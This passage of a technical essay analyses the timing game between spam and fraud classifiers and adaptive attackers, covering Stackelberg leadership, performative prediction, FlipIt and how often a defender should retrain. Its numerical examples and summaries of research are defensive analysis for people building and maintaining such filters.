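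Neither side knows the other's payoffs, so both have to learn. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the attackers have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average result approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. If the defender is slower, the attackers achieve this within each epoch, against a fixed classifier. If the defender is faster, they achieve it over many epochs, and the comparison accounts for how the defender would have reacted to each attack. This is harder because a slow attacker has to discover those reactions by trial and error, with one trial per epoch, whereas repeated small improvements are enough against a fixed classifier if the attackers' loss is convex.

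Shao and colleagues doubt that the usual definition of regret suits strategic classification. That definition normally assumes a fixed list of actions, but the disguises available to an applicant depend on the applicant's features and change from round to round. The set of disguises may also be very large or infinite. The assumption fits a spammer who always sells the same pills better than a gang that runs a new scam every day.

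A slow defender can't calculate how the attackers will respond, so it tries slightly different weights, as in Haghtalab and colleagues' classification setting, but keeps each version for a whole epoch. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the defender's Stackelberg regret over N epochs grows no faster than √d · N^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters, plus a term for the attackers' distance from their best responses. That term vanishes as epochs get longer. The proof requires the defender's loss to be convex once the attackers have responded. Even then, halving the average regret per epoch takes about 16 times as many epochs, which is slow if each one lasts a month.

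In *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023), epochs can stay the same length if the attackers take small steps downhill on a loss with enough curvature and start each epoch where they left off. If the steepest curvature is ten times the gentlest and the attackers take half the largest permitted step, the paper's formula requires 45 updates per epoch. If the ratio is a hundred, it requires 919. A defender that ends its epochs too early may over- or underestimate its classifier, because the attackers will seem to have nearly settled when they haven't. The defender therefore needs to know something about the attackers' speed, although it can plan for the slowest rate it considers possible.

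A fast defender has an easier job because it only needs to retrain until it reaches its best response before the attackers move again. If the attackers' updates depend continuously on what they have seen, both sides' average losses approach their losses at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the attackers as leader. This theorem covers only the limit as the length and number of epochs grow, and it gives no convergence rate.

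### A reversal that helps both sides

Zrnic and colleagues give an example with strategic users in which both sides gain when the defender gives up the first move.

The defender predicts an outcome from one feature. Before any gaming, the feature equals the outcome exactly, with mean 0 and variance 1. The users can all raise the feature by an amount m, up to a budget of B = 2, and they want high predictions. The defender multiplies the feature it sees by a weight a, and its loss is half the average squared error:

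(1 − a)²/2 + (a·m)²/2

The first part comes from giving the feature too little weight, and the second from the users' gaming. The users gain a·m, so their loss is −a·m.

If the defender leads with any positive weight a, the users raise the feature by the full 2. The defender's loss is then (1 − a)²/2 + 2a², which is lowest at a = 0.2. If the users lead by raising the feature by m, the defender's best response is a = 1/(1 + m²), so the users gain m/(1 + m²). This gain is highest at m = 1, because beyond that point the defender reduces the weight proportionally faster than the users increase m.

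| Who leads | Users' shift m | Defender's weight a | Defender's loss | Users' loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 | −0.4 |
| Users | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 | −0.5 |

When the users lead, they game the feature half as much as when they follow, and they get a higher payoff. When they follow, they can't benefit from restraint, because the weight is already fixed. With a budget of 1 or less, they use all of it whether they lead or follow, so the two equilibria are the same.

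The example assumes that the users act as a group. While the weight is 0.5, any single user could move by 2 and gain 1.0 instead of 0.5, with hardly any effect on the weight. If enough users did so, the restraint would collapse. The example also assumes that the prediction has no constant term. Since everyone shifts by the same amount, a defender with a constant term could subtract the shift and predict perfectly, whichever side led.

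Zrnic and colleagues' other example is closer to a spam filter. The defender uses logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs a probability, and only people who deserve rejection can change their features. They prove that neither side does worse when these people lead instead of the defender. They then simulated both orders for 50,000 epochs, with 100 data points and 200 fast updates per epoch. With a budget of 2 and 10% or 50% of the inputs deserving acceptance, both sides clearly did better when the people led. At 90% the two equilibria coincided, and with a budget of 1 they coincided at every share tested.

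Another set of runs replaced the gaming side's budget with a penalty that rose with the square of the change. The gap remained when the penalty was small. It shrank when the penalty was twenty times as large, and disappeared when, in addition, 90% of inputs deserved acceptance. If an epoch lasted a week, 50,000 of them would take about 960 years, so these runs are better evidence of where the learning ends up than of how soon it gets there.

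### The threshold filter in reverse

Now suppose the attacker in the threshold example must keep x fixed for a long time, and the defender sees x and retrains immediately. The defender can block the attack by setting θ = x, which gives a loss of (1 − x)² from false alarms, or tolerate it by setting θ = 1, which gives a loss of x.

| Attack x | Loss if the defender blocks it | Loss if the defender tolerates it | Better reply | Attacker's gain |
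| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | Tolerate | 0.20 |
| 0.38 | 0.384 | 0.38 | Tolerate | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Block | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 | Block | 0 |

The two losses are equal at x ≈ 0.382, so the attacker plays just below that. The defender then switches the filter off and loses 0.382, compared with 0.75 when it leads with θ = 0.5. Of this 0.368 reduction, 0.25 comes from eliminating false alarms and the rest from the weaker attack. The attacker gains 0.382, less than the 0.5 it gains as a follower.

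The same replies led to an endless cycle in the one-round example, where the attacker could adapt immediately. A slow attacker could also return to the top of the scale once the filter was off, but the defender would immediately block the stronger attack, and the attacker would gain nothing until its next update.

All this assumes that retraining is free and instant and that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that the defender takes days to react, the attacker keeps each attack for ten days, and the filter is off when a new attack starts. A cautious attack earns 0.382 a day, or 3.82 in total. An attack just below 1 earns about 1 a day until the defender blocks it. If blocking takes three days, the cautious attack is still better for the attacker, but if it takes four, the attacker chooses the stronger one. The defender's average loss is then about 0.40, and it exceeds 0.75 if blocking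 takes more than seven and a half days.

A defender's reaction time includes the wait for labels. The bank whose labels took 30 days would still be the leader if it retrained every night, because the fraudster needed only three days to adapt. Any response delay the bank deliberately adds makes its position as leader more secure.

Missing labels cause a different problem. If the defender learns of only half the attacks, it estimates that it loses x/2 by tolerating them, and it blocks only when its loss from blocking, (1 − x)², is smaller. The attacker can then raise x to 0.5, where the defender loses 0.5 but believes it loses 0.25.

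The convergence theorem for fast defenders doesn't cover this filter, because the attacker's payoff drops from 0.382 to 0 at the point where the defender starts blocking. A real attacker would have to find that point by trial and error, and would receive no payoff for an epoch each time it overshot.

### Whether it is better to follow

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower can adapt to the leader's choice. If both sides use fixed actions, following is strictly better unless the game has a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions, in which case the order makes no difference. The filter isn't quite zero-sum, but the defender still does no worse by following, because at any threshold the attack that gains the attacker most also harms the defender most. Zrnic and colleagues use this property in their proof for logistic regression.

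Randomisation can make it irrelevant to the defender who leads. Suppose the slow attacker commits to a mix of attacks between 0.30 and 1, most of them weak. The fast defender can learn the proportions but not how strong the next attack will be. With the right mix, every threshold in that range gives the defender a loss of about 0.49, the same as when it leads with the randomised filter described earlier. The attacker has good reason to randomise, because a slightly weaker mix makes tolerating every attack the defender's best response and raises the attacker's gain from 0.382 to almost 0.49.

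Outside zero-sum games, moving first can be better or worse than moving second. Suppose a fraud causes a bank a loss of 0.3, and prosecuting the fraudster would cost another 0.5. If the bank credibly commits to prosecuting every fraud, nobody attempts one and the bank loses nothing. If the fraudster moves first, the bank accepts the loss of 0.3 because prosecution would only add to it. The commitment is valuable because it costs the bank nothing when it deters fraud, whereas a strict spam filter causes false alarms even when nobody attacks.

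Many results on the advantage of leading compare leading with moving simultaneously but not with following. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs in two-player games are at least as high as in the simultaneous game. They add that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, which matters to a defender facing many independent attackers. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives a similar result for games with continuous choices and a unique best response, and notes that the follower may or may not prefer simultaneous play.

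Under the conditions in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010), a company that follows an identical rival earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once. In the security game of *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), which has a single attacker, the defender does strictly better by moving first than by moving simultaneously only for some combinations of the two sides' costs.

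These preferences also affect how fast each side wants to update. In the regression example, both sides want the users to lead, so they have no reason to compete over speed. In the filter with fixed actions, both want to follow, so each tries to react faster than the other. Zrnic and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which both want to lead. Each then slows down to make the other react, and in the extreme they might never interact.

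### Committing to a model or to a rule

A provider that retrains every two hours may have committed to a rule for choosing filters, even though it hasn't committed to any particular filter. If the spammers know the rule and the provider keeps to it, the provider still leads, but in a larger game where its action is the rule. The delayed learner of Haghtalab and colleagues leads in this sense because it announces its update policy before the first round.

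The defender can do better than always giving the best response to the latest attack. Suppose it announces that it will tolerate attacks of strength below 0.1 and block anything stronger, however many false alarms this causes. An attacker that believes this will attack at a strength just below 0.1.

| What the defender does | What the attacker does | Defender's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits to θ = 0.5 | Plays just below 0.5 | 0.75 |
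| Commits to published odds and hides each draw | Plays anything from 0.30 to 1 | 0.49 |
| Gives its best response to a slow attacker with a fixed x | Plays just below 0.382 | 0.38 |
| Commits to blocking everything from 0.1 up | Plays just below 0.1 | 0.10 |

The result in the last row depends on the attacker believing the defender's threat. If the attacker tests the threat by playing 0.2, the defender loses 0.64 from false alarms by carrying it out, but only 0.2 by tolerating the attack. As with the response delay, the defender will be tempted to make an exception, and the attacker knows this. A malicious competitor might even send such attacks just to make the provider carry out the threat.

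A leader that commits to each model in turn can still be manipulated if its rule for choosing models is naive. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), a leader asks the follower for its payoffs and commits to the best strategy against them. The follower sends false reports and works out from the resulting commitments how the leader's payoffs change. It can then find the false report that benefits it most. Each commitment is a proper Stackelberg commitment given the leader's beliefs, but the follower controls those beliefs. The paper suggests that the same could happen when rangers learn a patrol strategy from poachers' behaviour.

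Albert and colleagues report that the gains from learning in their games don't come only from the leader's ability to commit. They can compute the optimal policy with a mixed-integer linear program, a standard but often slow type of optimisation. They also offer faster approximations.

In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), the leader chooses a single predictor before the follower responds. Because the leader has a model of the follower's options, it can compare predictors before deploying any of them, possibly with one dataset. Retraining methods can work without such a model, but they need new data after each deployment.

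### When neither side is clearly faster

According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Zrnic and colleagues showed that learning can be more stable when the two sides update at different speeds. In practice, the two speeds may be too close for this to help. Some attackers adapt within hours and others take weeks, so the defender's data contain responses to several of its past classifiers.

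Performative prediction is the framework for such problems, in which deploying a model changes the data it receives. The distribution map assigns to each model the data that results from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The optimal model is the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game. In the threshold example, the optimal model is θ = 0.5. No threshold is stable there, because the attacker always moves just below the current one and the defender then wants to change it. In the regression example, a = 0.2 is both optimal and stable.

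The distribution map leaves out how long the change takes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change in a navigation system, while loan applicants may need years to adapt to a bank's model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next round's data depend on both the current model and the current data. In one of its examples, a fixed share of the data moves to the new response each round.

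Suppose the filter's defender introduces θ = 0.5 while all attacks are at 0.8, and each round 10% of the attackers who haven't yet adapted do so. After one round, 90% of attacks are still at 0.8. If the defender retrains on these data, it will choose θ = 0.8, which has a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a threshold low enough to catch the adapted attacks as well. The lower threshold has the smaller loss only after six rounds. A defender that retrains sooner therefore abandons its best commitment before most attackers have responded to it.

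Gradual adaptation can also make retraining unstable where it would otherwise settle. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the model predicts a single number, and the best prediction is the last observed value. Without memory, suppose the next value is 1 + 0.6 times the prediction. Retraining from a prediction of 1 then gives 1.6, 1.96 and so on, approaching 2.5. With memory, the next value also includes 0.6 times the previous value, so the predictions become 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. If both factors are below 0.5, the predictions settle.

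Their general theorem has a similar condition. Retraining in every round converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to both the current model and the previous data, and if the loss is smooth and has enough curvature. Under slightly different conditions, every stable model is also close to an optimal one, although the bound on the distance grows quickly as the response gets stronger. The filter doesn't meet these conditions because its loss jumps when an attack crosses the threshold. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether the real world meets them. The survey also states that no known real dataset records how a population responded to a series of deployed models.

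Brown and colleagues simulated retraining using the records of 18,357 borrowers. Three groups started with identical data, but one responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. When responses were weak or moderate, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing, so a defender may get good results without reaching a stable model. With moderate responses, the group responding to the current model received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds, after which the difference disappeared. Attackers who learn about each new filter first would presumably have a similar temporary advantage.

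The best model also depends on whether the population has adapted to it by the time it is used. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) calls it slow deployment if people have adapted to the current model and rapid deployment if they haven't yet. Suppose an event has had a 70% chance for some time, and 30% of its future chance depends on the forecast. By the paper's formulas, a forecaster judged once under slow deployment should say 85%. This raises the true chance to 74.5%, and the gain from a more predictable outcome outweighs the loss from exaggerating. A forecaster judged once under rapid deployment should say 70%, because the forecast can't affect the outcome in time. If it will be judged again in the next round and gives that round a weight of 0.9, it should say about 76%. A forecaster that updates quickly can therefore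 safely ignore the population's response only if it gives later rounds no weight.

If attackers are still learning when the defender begins to experiment, the defender's early results can be misleading in the same way as the filter's first round. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) addresses this with an algorithm for leaders who choose from a short list of actions. The leader first tries each action a set number of times and discards the results, because the follower is still learning how to respond. The leader then starts to learn which action is best.

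## How often to retrain

The earlier models mostly leave out the drawbacks of an update, apart from its effect on the attacker. In practice, retraining takes computing time, labels and testing, and a new classifier may block legitimate messages that the old one let through. The defender therefore has to choose a retraining interval T, the time between deployments.

### A schedule from a simple model

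As an illustration, suppose each retraining costs c. The defender loses l₀ per day until the attacker finds a way through the current classifier, and l₁ per day afterwards. The difference, Δ = l₁ − l₀, is the daily damage from a working attack. The attacker has to start again each time the defender deploys a new classifier.

Suppose first that the attacker always needs d days. If the retraining interval T is d or less, no attack works, and the average daily loss is l₀ + c/T, which falls as T grows. If T is longer than d, the average daily loss is l₁ − (dΔ − c)/T. When c is below dΔ, this loss rises with T, so the best interval is d. When c is above dΔ, the loss keeps falling towards l₁ as T grows, so the defender should never retrain.

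Now suppose that the attacker finds a way through at random, at a constant rate λ, so that it needs 1/λ days on average. The average daily loss becomes

l₁ − [(Δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − c]/T

and the best T solves

(Δ/λ)[1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT)] = c.

The left side rises from 0 towards Δ/λ as T grows, so the equation has one solution if c is below Δ/λ. Otherwise, no finite interval is best. At the solution, the average loss equals l₀ + Δ(1 − e^(−λT)), the expected daily loss at the end of the interval. The defender should therefore retrain once the expected loss for the next day has risen to the average over the whole cycle.

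The table uses l₀ = 0.1, l₁ = 0.9 and c = 1.

| Interval T in days | Attacker always needs 10 days | Random, 10 days on average | Random, 20 days on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Never | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With λ = 0.1, the best retraining interval is about 6.1 days and the average loss is about 0.47. If a longer outcome delay halves λ, the best interval rises to about 8.1 days and the average loss falls to about 0.37.

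When T is short compared with 1/λ, the solution is roughly √(2c/(Δλ)). This gives 5.0 and 7.1 days here, about a day too short in each case. Because the interval scales roughly with 1/√λ, halving λ makes it only about 1.4 times as long. The defender doesn't need to choose the interval precisely. With λ = 0.1, a defender who retrains every 4 to 10 days loses at most 0.03 a day more than with the best interval. Daily retraining, however, is worse than never retraining.

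### Whether a new model makes the attacker start again

If the attacker always needs d days, the best schedule replaces the classifier just before the attack starts to work. At that point the defender has no examples of the successful attack to train on. The new classifier helps only if it differs from the old one in ways that the attacker hasn't explored. In the threshold example, deploying θ = 0.5 again every week would achieve nothing, because the attacker already plays just below 0.5.

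Random discovery requires a weaker assumption. An attacker with the same chance of success every day makes no progress before it succeeds, so it loses nothing if the classifier changes before then. Retraining therefore helps only when it closes a way through that the attacker has already found. If each retraining does so with probability q, retraining is worthwhile only if c is below qΔ/λ. With the numbers above and λ = 0.1, q must exceed 1/8. At q = 0.5, the best interval is about 5 days and the average loss is 0.65 instead of 0.47.

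There is some evidence that q can be low if the defender only replaces one model with another. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, study detectors for accounts that states use to spread messages covertly on Twitter. They trained simulated accounts to evade some detectors, then tested them against six published detectors the accounts had never faced. Much of the evasion carried over, even though the detectors work in quite different ways. Against the most evasive group of accounts, the F₁ score (which combines missed and false detections, and is 1 for a perfect detector) fell from 0.83 to 0.21 for a random forest based on account behaviour, and from 0.88 to 0.26 for a language model that reads the posts. The best of the six, which also uses links between accounts, fell from 0.92 to 0.60.

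To close a particular way through, then, the defender probably needs labeled examples of it, which arrive only after the label delay. Suppose labels take 30 days, retraining can't close a way through until the labels for those examples arrive, and λ is 0.1. The defender is then safe for 10 days on average before each run of successful attacks, which lasts at least 30 days. Even if retraining were free and continuous, the average loss would be 0.70. At c = 1, retraining every 6 days gives a loss of 0.88, hardly better than the 0.90 from never retraining. With this delay, the best fixed interval is about 45 days, which gives a loss of 0.78.

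A defender that retrains only when labels reveal a new attack does better than any fixed schedule in this model, because it never replaces a classifier that still works. Its average loss is about 0.73 with a label delay of 30 days and 0.20 with immediate labels. However, such a defender lets the attacker decide when it retrains, which is risky if the attacker wants to mislead it.

### FlipIt and the attacker's costs

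The schedule above treats λ as fixed, but an attacker that has to pay for each new method may attack less often, or stop, if the defender retrains quickly. Timing games include this choice. The best known is *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), which was motivated by attackers that steal keys or take over machines without anyone noticing. Two players compete for control of a resource. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move, and neither knows who is in control until it moves. A player's benefit is the share of time it spends in control minus its average spending on moves.

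In the simplest version of the game, each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every T days and the attacker moves less often. An attack lands at a random point in the defender's interval, so the attacker keeps control for T/2 days on average. If a day of control is worth 1 and an attack costs k, attacking is profitable only if T is greater than 2k.

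If each move costs the attacker 2 and the defender 0.5, the defender can make attacking unprofitable by committing to move slightly more often than every 4 days. It then keeps control at a cost of about 0.125 a day, for a net benefit of about 0.875. Without a commitment, the defender would want to slow down as soon as the attacks stopped, and the attacks would resume. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender moves every 4 days and the attacker every 16. The attacker holds the resource for an eighth of the time, which just covers its costs, and the defender's net benefit is 0.75. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the player with the higher move cost has a net benefit of zero in this equilibrium, and that both players do if their costs are equal.

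If the attacker moves every A days, the defender's best interval is √(2cA), where c is the cost of the defender's move. This is the same square root as in the schedule above, with Δ = 1 and λ = 1/A. The schedule is therefore roughly the defender's half of FlipIt, but it leaves out the possibility of driving the attacker away. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend driving the attacker away by making the defender's move cost as low as possible, for example by running systems on virtual machines that are easy to refresh.

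FlipIt is an imperfect analogy for a classifier. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), whose version of the game adds insiders, states that no one can control only part of the resource, but a filter can let through one kind of scam and block all others. A move in FlipIt also always succeeds, which corresponds to q = 1.

### Regular or random intervals

A regular schedule has an advantage if the attacker can't observe it. Suppose the defender moves every 4 days on average. If the intervals are regular, an attack that starts at a random time lasts 2 days on average. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, so that a move is equally likely at any moment, the attack lasts 4 days on average. This is because a random time is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular play beats every other schedule with the same average rate if the intervals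 are independent and neither player gets any feedback.

The result changes if the attacker learns, each time it moves, exactly when the defender last moved. If the defender moves on a regular schedule, the attacker can strike immediately after each of the defender's moves and keep control most of the time. If the defender's intervals are exponentially distributed, knowing when it last moved doesn't help predict when it will move next, so the attacker's best strategy is to ignore that information and move at regular intervals. In simulations, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time plus a random time after each move.

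This advice assumes that an attack works instantly. Attackers usually need time to find a method that works against a classifier, and they can often tell that the classifier has changed because their attempts start to fail. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, describes a variant by Laszka and colleagues in which the defender's moves are visible and the attacker's take time. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) also assumes that the attacker can fully observe the defender. It proves that, when both sides have limited resources, defending at regular intervals and attacking after independent random waits are best responses to each other.

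The schedule model gives a similar answer. If the attacker starts searching again after every deployment, drawing the retraining intervals from an exponential distribution with a mean of 6.1 days raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.57, because most of the damage occurs in the long intervals. So a defender should probably randomise its retraining dates only if attackers can exploit known dates, as a spammer could by saving a working method and using it right after each deployment.

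### When the search itself is expensive

In moving target defence, the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that what attackers have learned about it goes out of date. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* is an online game that adapts FlipIt to this setting. After each change, the attacker needs a random amount of time to find the system, and the defender learns when the latest attack happened only when it moves again. The instructions advise the player to learn the distribution of search times and schedule moves accordingly, which in the simple model means estimating the parameter λ. *QFlip* (2019) automates this kind of learning in FlipIt itself, using reinforcement learning to adapt its timing to the opponent.

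A defender that commits to a schedule can also use it to discourage the attacker from searching. Suppose the attacker loses 0.4 for each day of searching, succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a day, and then gains 0.8 a day until the next retraining. With r days left, another day of searching gives the attacker roughly a 10% chance of gaining 0.8r, so it is worthwhile only if 0.08r is above 0.4, which means r must be above 5. If the defender publishes a five-day schedule and every retraining blocks whatever the attacker has found, the attacker has no reason to start. The defender's loss is then 0.1 + 1/5 = 0.30, compared with 0.47 for the schedule that takes λ as given.

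If searching costs the attacker only 0.2 a day, the defender has to retrain every 2.5 days to deter it, and the defender's loss rises to 0.50. The defender then loses less by letting some attacks succeed. Raising the attacker's search cost, perhaps by charging for new accounts, can therefore help the defender more than retraining faster.

The attacker may also be the one that plans ahead. *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (2009) models spammers and a filter's operator as players in a Stackelberg game and considers what happens when one of them is the natural leader. If retraining itself adds to the defender's loss, an attacker who leads can keep the attack just too weak to trigger it, like the slow attacker in the threshold example. At c = 1, a defender whose fix would last ten days gains from retraining only if the attack adds more than 0.1 to the defender's daily loss.

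A defender could also use a classifier that takes attackers longer to beat. *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) solves for an equilibrium between a classifier and an adversary that transforms the data. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, the equilibrium classifier was more robust to later manipulation. In the schedule model, halving λ saves about 0.10 a day, so a defender could accept slightly lower accuracy if attackers needed twice as long to beat the classifier.

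### Deploying after every example or after many

A defender can keep training a model without deploying it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to time deployment when the data depend on the latest deployed model. The "greedy" method updates the model on each new example and deploys it immediately. The "lazy" method updates the model on many examples, all collected in response to the same deployed model, before deploying it again.

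Both methods approach a stable model under conditions much like those of Brown and colleagues. The lazy method needs fewer deployments but more data. According to the bounds, reducing the squared distance from the stable model by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many deployments and examples with the greedy method, and about three times as many deployments and 30 times as many examples with a lazy method that collects k² examples before its k-th deployment.

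The better choice also depends on how strongly people respond to the model. In one experiment, the model estimates an average that equals 10 plus a fraction of the published estimate. If the fraction is 0.2, the stable estimate is 12.5, close to the starting value of 10, and the greedy method reaches it faster. If the fraction is 0.9, the stable estimate is 100. Every deployment moves the average almost as far as the estimate, and the lazy method does better.

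A credit-scoring simulation showed the same pattern. Greedy deployment was better when applicants could barely change their features, but lazy deployment was clearly better when they responded about 10,000 times more strongly than the convergence proof allows. In that case, lazy deployment improved further when the defender collected more data between deployments. Attackers are presumably closer to the applicants who responded strongly, since they may change almost anything about an attack to get it through.

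This reason to wait differs from the one in the section on misleading attackers, because here nobody is trying to mislead the defender. The defender waits only to fit the model properly to one set of responses. The simulated applicants respond fully and immediately to each deployment. If applicants adapted gradually, the defender would have a further reason to wait.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that a defender can check whether a model is stable by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the new model does any better. It compares stable models to echo chambers, because data collected under such a model never contradict it. A defender that stops retraining because the results no longer change may therefore have settled on a poor classifier.

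How quickly the retrained models stop changing depends on how strongly attackers respond to them. Under certain conditions, each full retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5, ten retrainings leave at most about a thousandth of the original distance, but if it is 0.9, they can leave about a third.

### Retraining on labels from the old model

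Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, a defender may let the current classifier label new data and train the next one on the results. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, show how this can go wrong even when no one is malicious. In their model, applicants adapt to the previous round's classifier. The defender then adds them to its training data with the classifier's labels, along with a smaller number of people labelled by humans.

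In their illustration, the training set starts with two qualified and two unqualified people. Four applicants adapt, and the classifier accepts all four, although one is still unqualified. Humans label two more people, and seven of the ten examples now count as qualified. A classifier trained on these data accepts more people, so the next round adds more positive examples.

Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises in every round. The rate approaches 100% if human labels are scarce enough compared with the classifier's own. In several of their datasets, this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 from the classifier. The share of people who are actually qualified can fall at the same time, because people have less reason to improve when the classifier accepts more of them.

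Their applicants become better qualified when they change their features, but a spammer who rewords a message is still sending spam. Each spam message that gets through and is labeled "legitimate" therefore adds an error to the training data, just as an unreported attack does. Retraining more often doesn't correct these errors and may spread them faster, since each new classifier produces labels for the next. The number of reliable labels per retraining may therefore matter more than the number of retrainings.

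### Two experiments from 2026

*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies how often spammers adapt. It uses real spam data and simulates tricks such as disguising keywords and replacing words. In each round, the attackers respond to the current classifier and the defender then updates it. The five settings range from one to five rounds within the same period.

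The paper compares two ways to update the classifier. Fine-tuning retrains it on the original and the manipulated messages. In-context learning gives a pretrained model a table of labelled examples with each new input, so an update only changes the table. Fine-tuning took more time and more manipulated examples as the rounds became more frequent, while in-context learning needed much less of both.

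This comparison gives evidence about the update cost c but not about the best interval T, because it fixes the schedule at one update per round and doesn't measure how many attacks get through. In the schedule model with λ = 0.1, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 shortens the best interval from 6.1 to 1.7 days and reduces the average loss from 0.47 to 0.22. The loss would fall by less in practice if the defender had to wait for labels from real attackers.

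Tian and Rizoiu studied the opposite case, a defender that never updates. They froze four detectors and trained new attackers against each one for 100 training iterations, with five repetitions. Each attacker chose the emotion and timing of its posts and whether each was original or a retweet. The attacker gained 1 if the detector passed the account at the end and lost 1 if the detector flagged it. It never saw the detector's internal scores.

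Each attacker started with behaviour copied from real campaigns, trained to attract reactions, or trained to evade another detector. The table gives the highest miss rate after 100 iterations across these three starting points.

| Detector's training | Worst-case miss rate | False-alarm rate before the new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 past campaigns only | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One group of simulated attackers that adapted to it | 0.64 | 0.13 |
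| Attackers from ten different games, in random order | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| The same attackers, from easiest to hardest | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The last detector also had the fewest false alarms, so it wasn't simply stricter. Its advantage seems to come from training against many kinds of attacker. The second detector, which had adapted to attackers trained for evasion, missed only 31% of new attackers that started the same way, but 64% of those that started by copying real campaigns.

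In the schedule model, better training can lower both λ and l₁. Against the detector trained only on past campaigns, the most successful attackers raised the miss rate from 0.46 to 0.81. Against the best detector, the highest final miss rate was 0.23, up from 0.15. If these rates were daily losses and attackers took ten days on average to adapt, retraining would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 3.5 for the first detector and less than 0.8 for the second. At c = 1, the defender would therefore retrain the first on a schedule and not retrain the second.

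The study also gives a rough estimate of how quickly attackers adapt. On validation data, they first pushed the weakest detector's miss rate above 0.5 after 14 to 41 iterations, depending on their starting point, and never did so against the strongest detector. But some of these times fit poorly with the final results. Against the detector trained in random order, one group of attackers passed 0.5 after 72 iterations on the validation data but ended at 0.37 on the test data. The ranking of the detectors is therefore more reliable than the exact times.

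Iterations also don't convert directly into days. If operators needed a week to learn which accounts had survived before each adjustment, 14 iterations would take more than three months. Each iteration also uses a whole batch of simulated accounts, which a small operator may not have. The test stopped after 100 iterations, so it doesn't show how long the best detector would have remained effective against a more persistent attacker.

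The part of the study that uses only real accounts gives some indication of how quickly a detector goes out of date. On campaigns from 2021, the detector trained only on past campaigns had an F₁ of 0.74 when its training data ran through 2020 and 0.55 when the data ended in 2019. The best detector, which was trained against adaptive opponents, dropped less than half as much, from 0.86 to 0.79. The operators of these campaigns weren't responding to either detector, so deployed detectors could go out of date faster than this.

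### Finding out which attacker it is

Frequent retraining helps against attackers who adapt slowly, while waiting longer to respond helps against attackers who manipulate the retraining. Label delay makes both strategies less effective, because a defender who retrains often still lacks labeled examples of new attacks, and one who waits takes even longer to respond to them.

Separating the retraining interval T from the response delay D reduces the conflict. A bank can deploy a new classifier every six days and still ignore all data from the last 70 days. If the classifiers differ in ways that fraudsters can't predict, those who lag will keep aiming at an old classifier, and recent decoys won't affect any of the classifiers. But the bank can't learn quickly from a new kind of fraud, so it still has to choose between speed and caution, though only for attacks that it needs recent examples to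 stop.

The defender's own records can help with that choice.

| What the defender observes | Likely explanation | Sensible change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks fail after each deployment and recover over several days | Attackers lag | Shorten T if the damage justifies the cost |
| Attacks succeed equally often before and after deployment | New classifiers don't close what attackers have found | Change the features or training data before the schedule |
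| Leaving out recent data gives better results on later attacks | Recent data are misleading | Lengthen D |
| Most new attacks first appear in the labels weeks later | Label delay dominates | Get labels sooner |

For the first two rows, the defender can keep the old classifier running on a random 5% of traffic after each deployment and compare the share of attacks that pass each version. This is better than comparing one week with the next, because the number and type of attacks may change for other reasons. The defender should select the 5% by message rather than by account, because otherwise an attacker can find the accounts that still face the old classifier and send everything through them.

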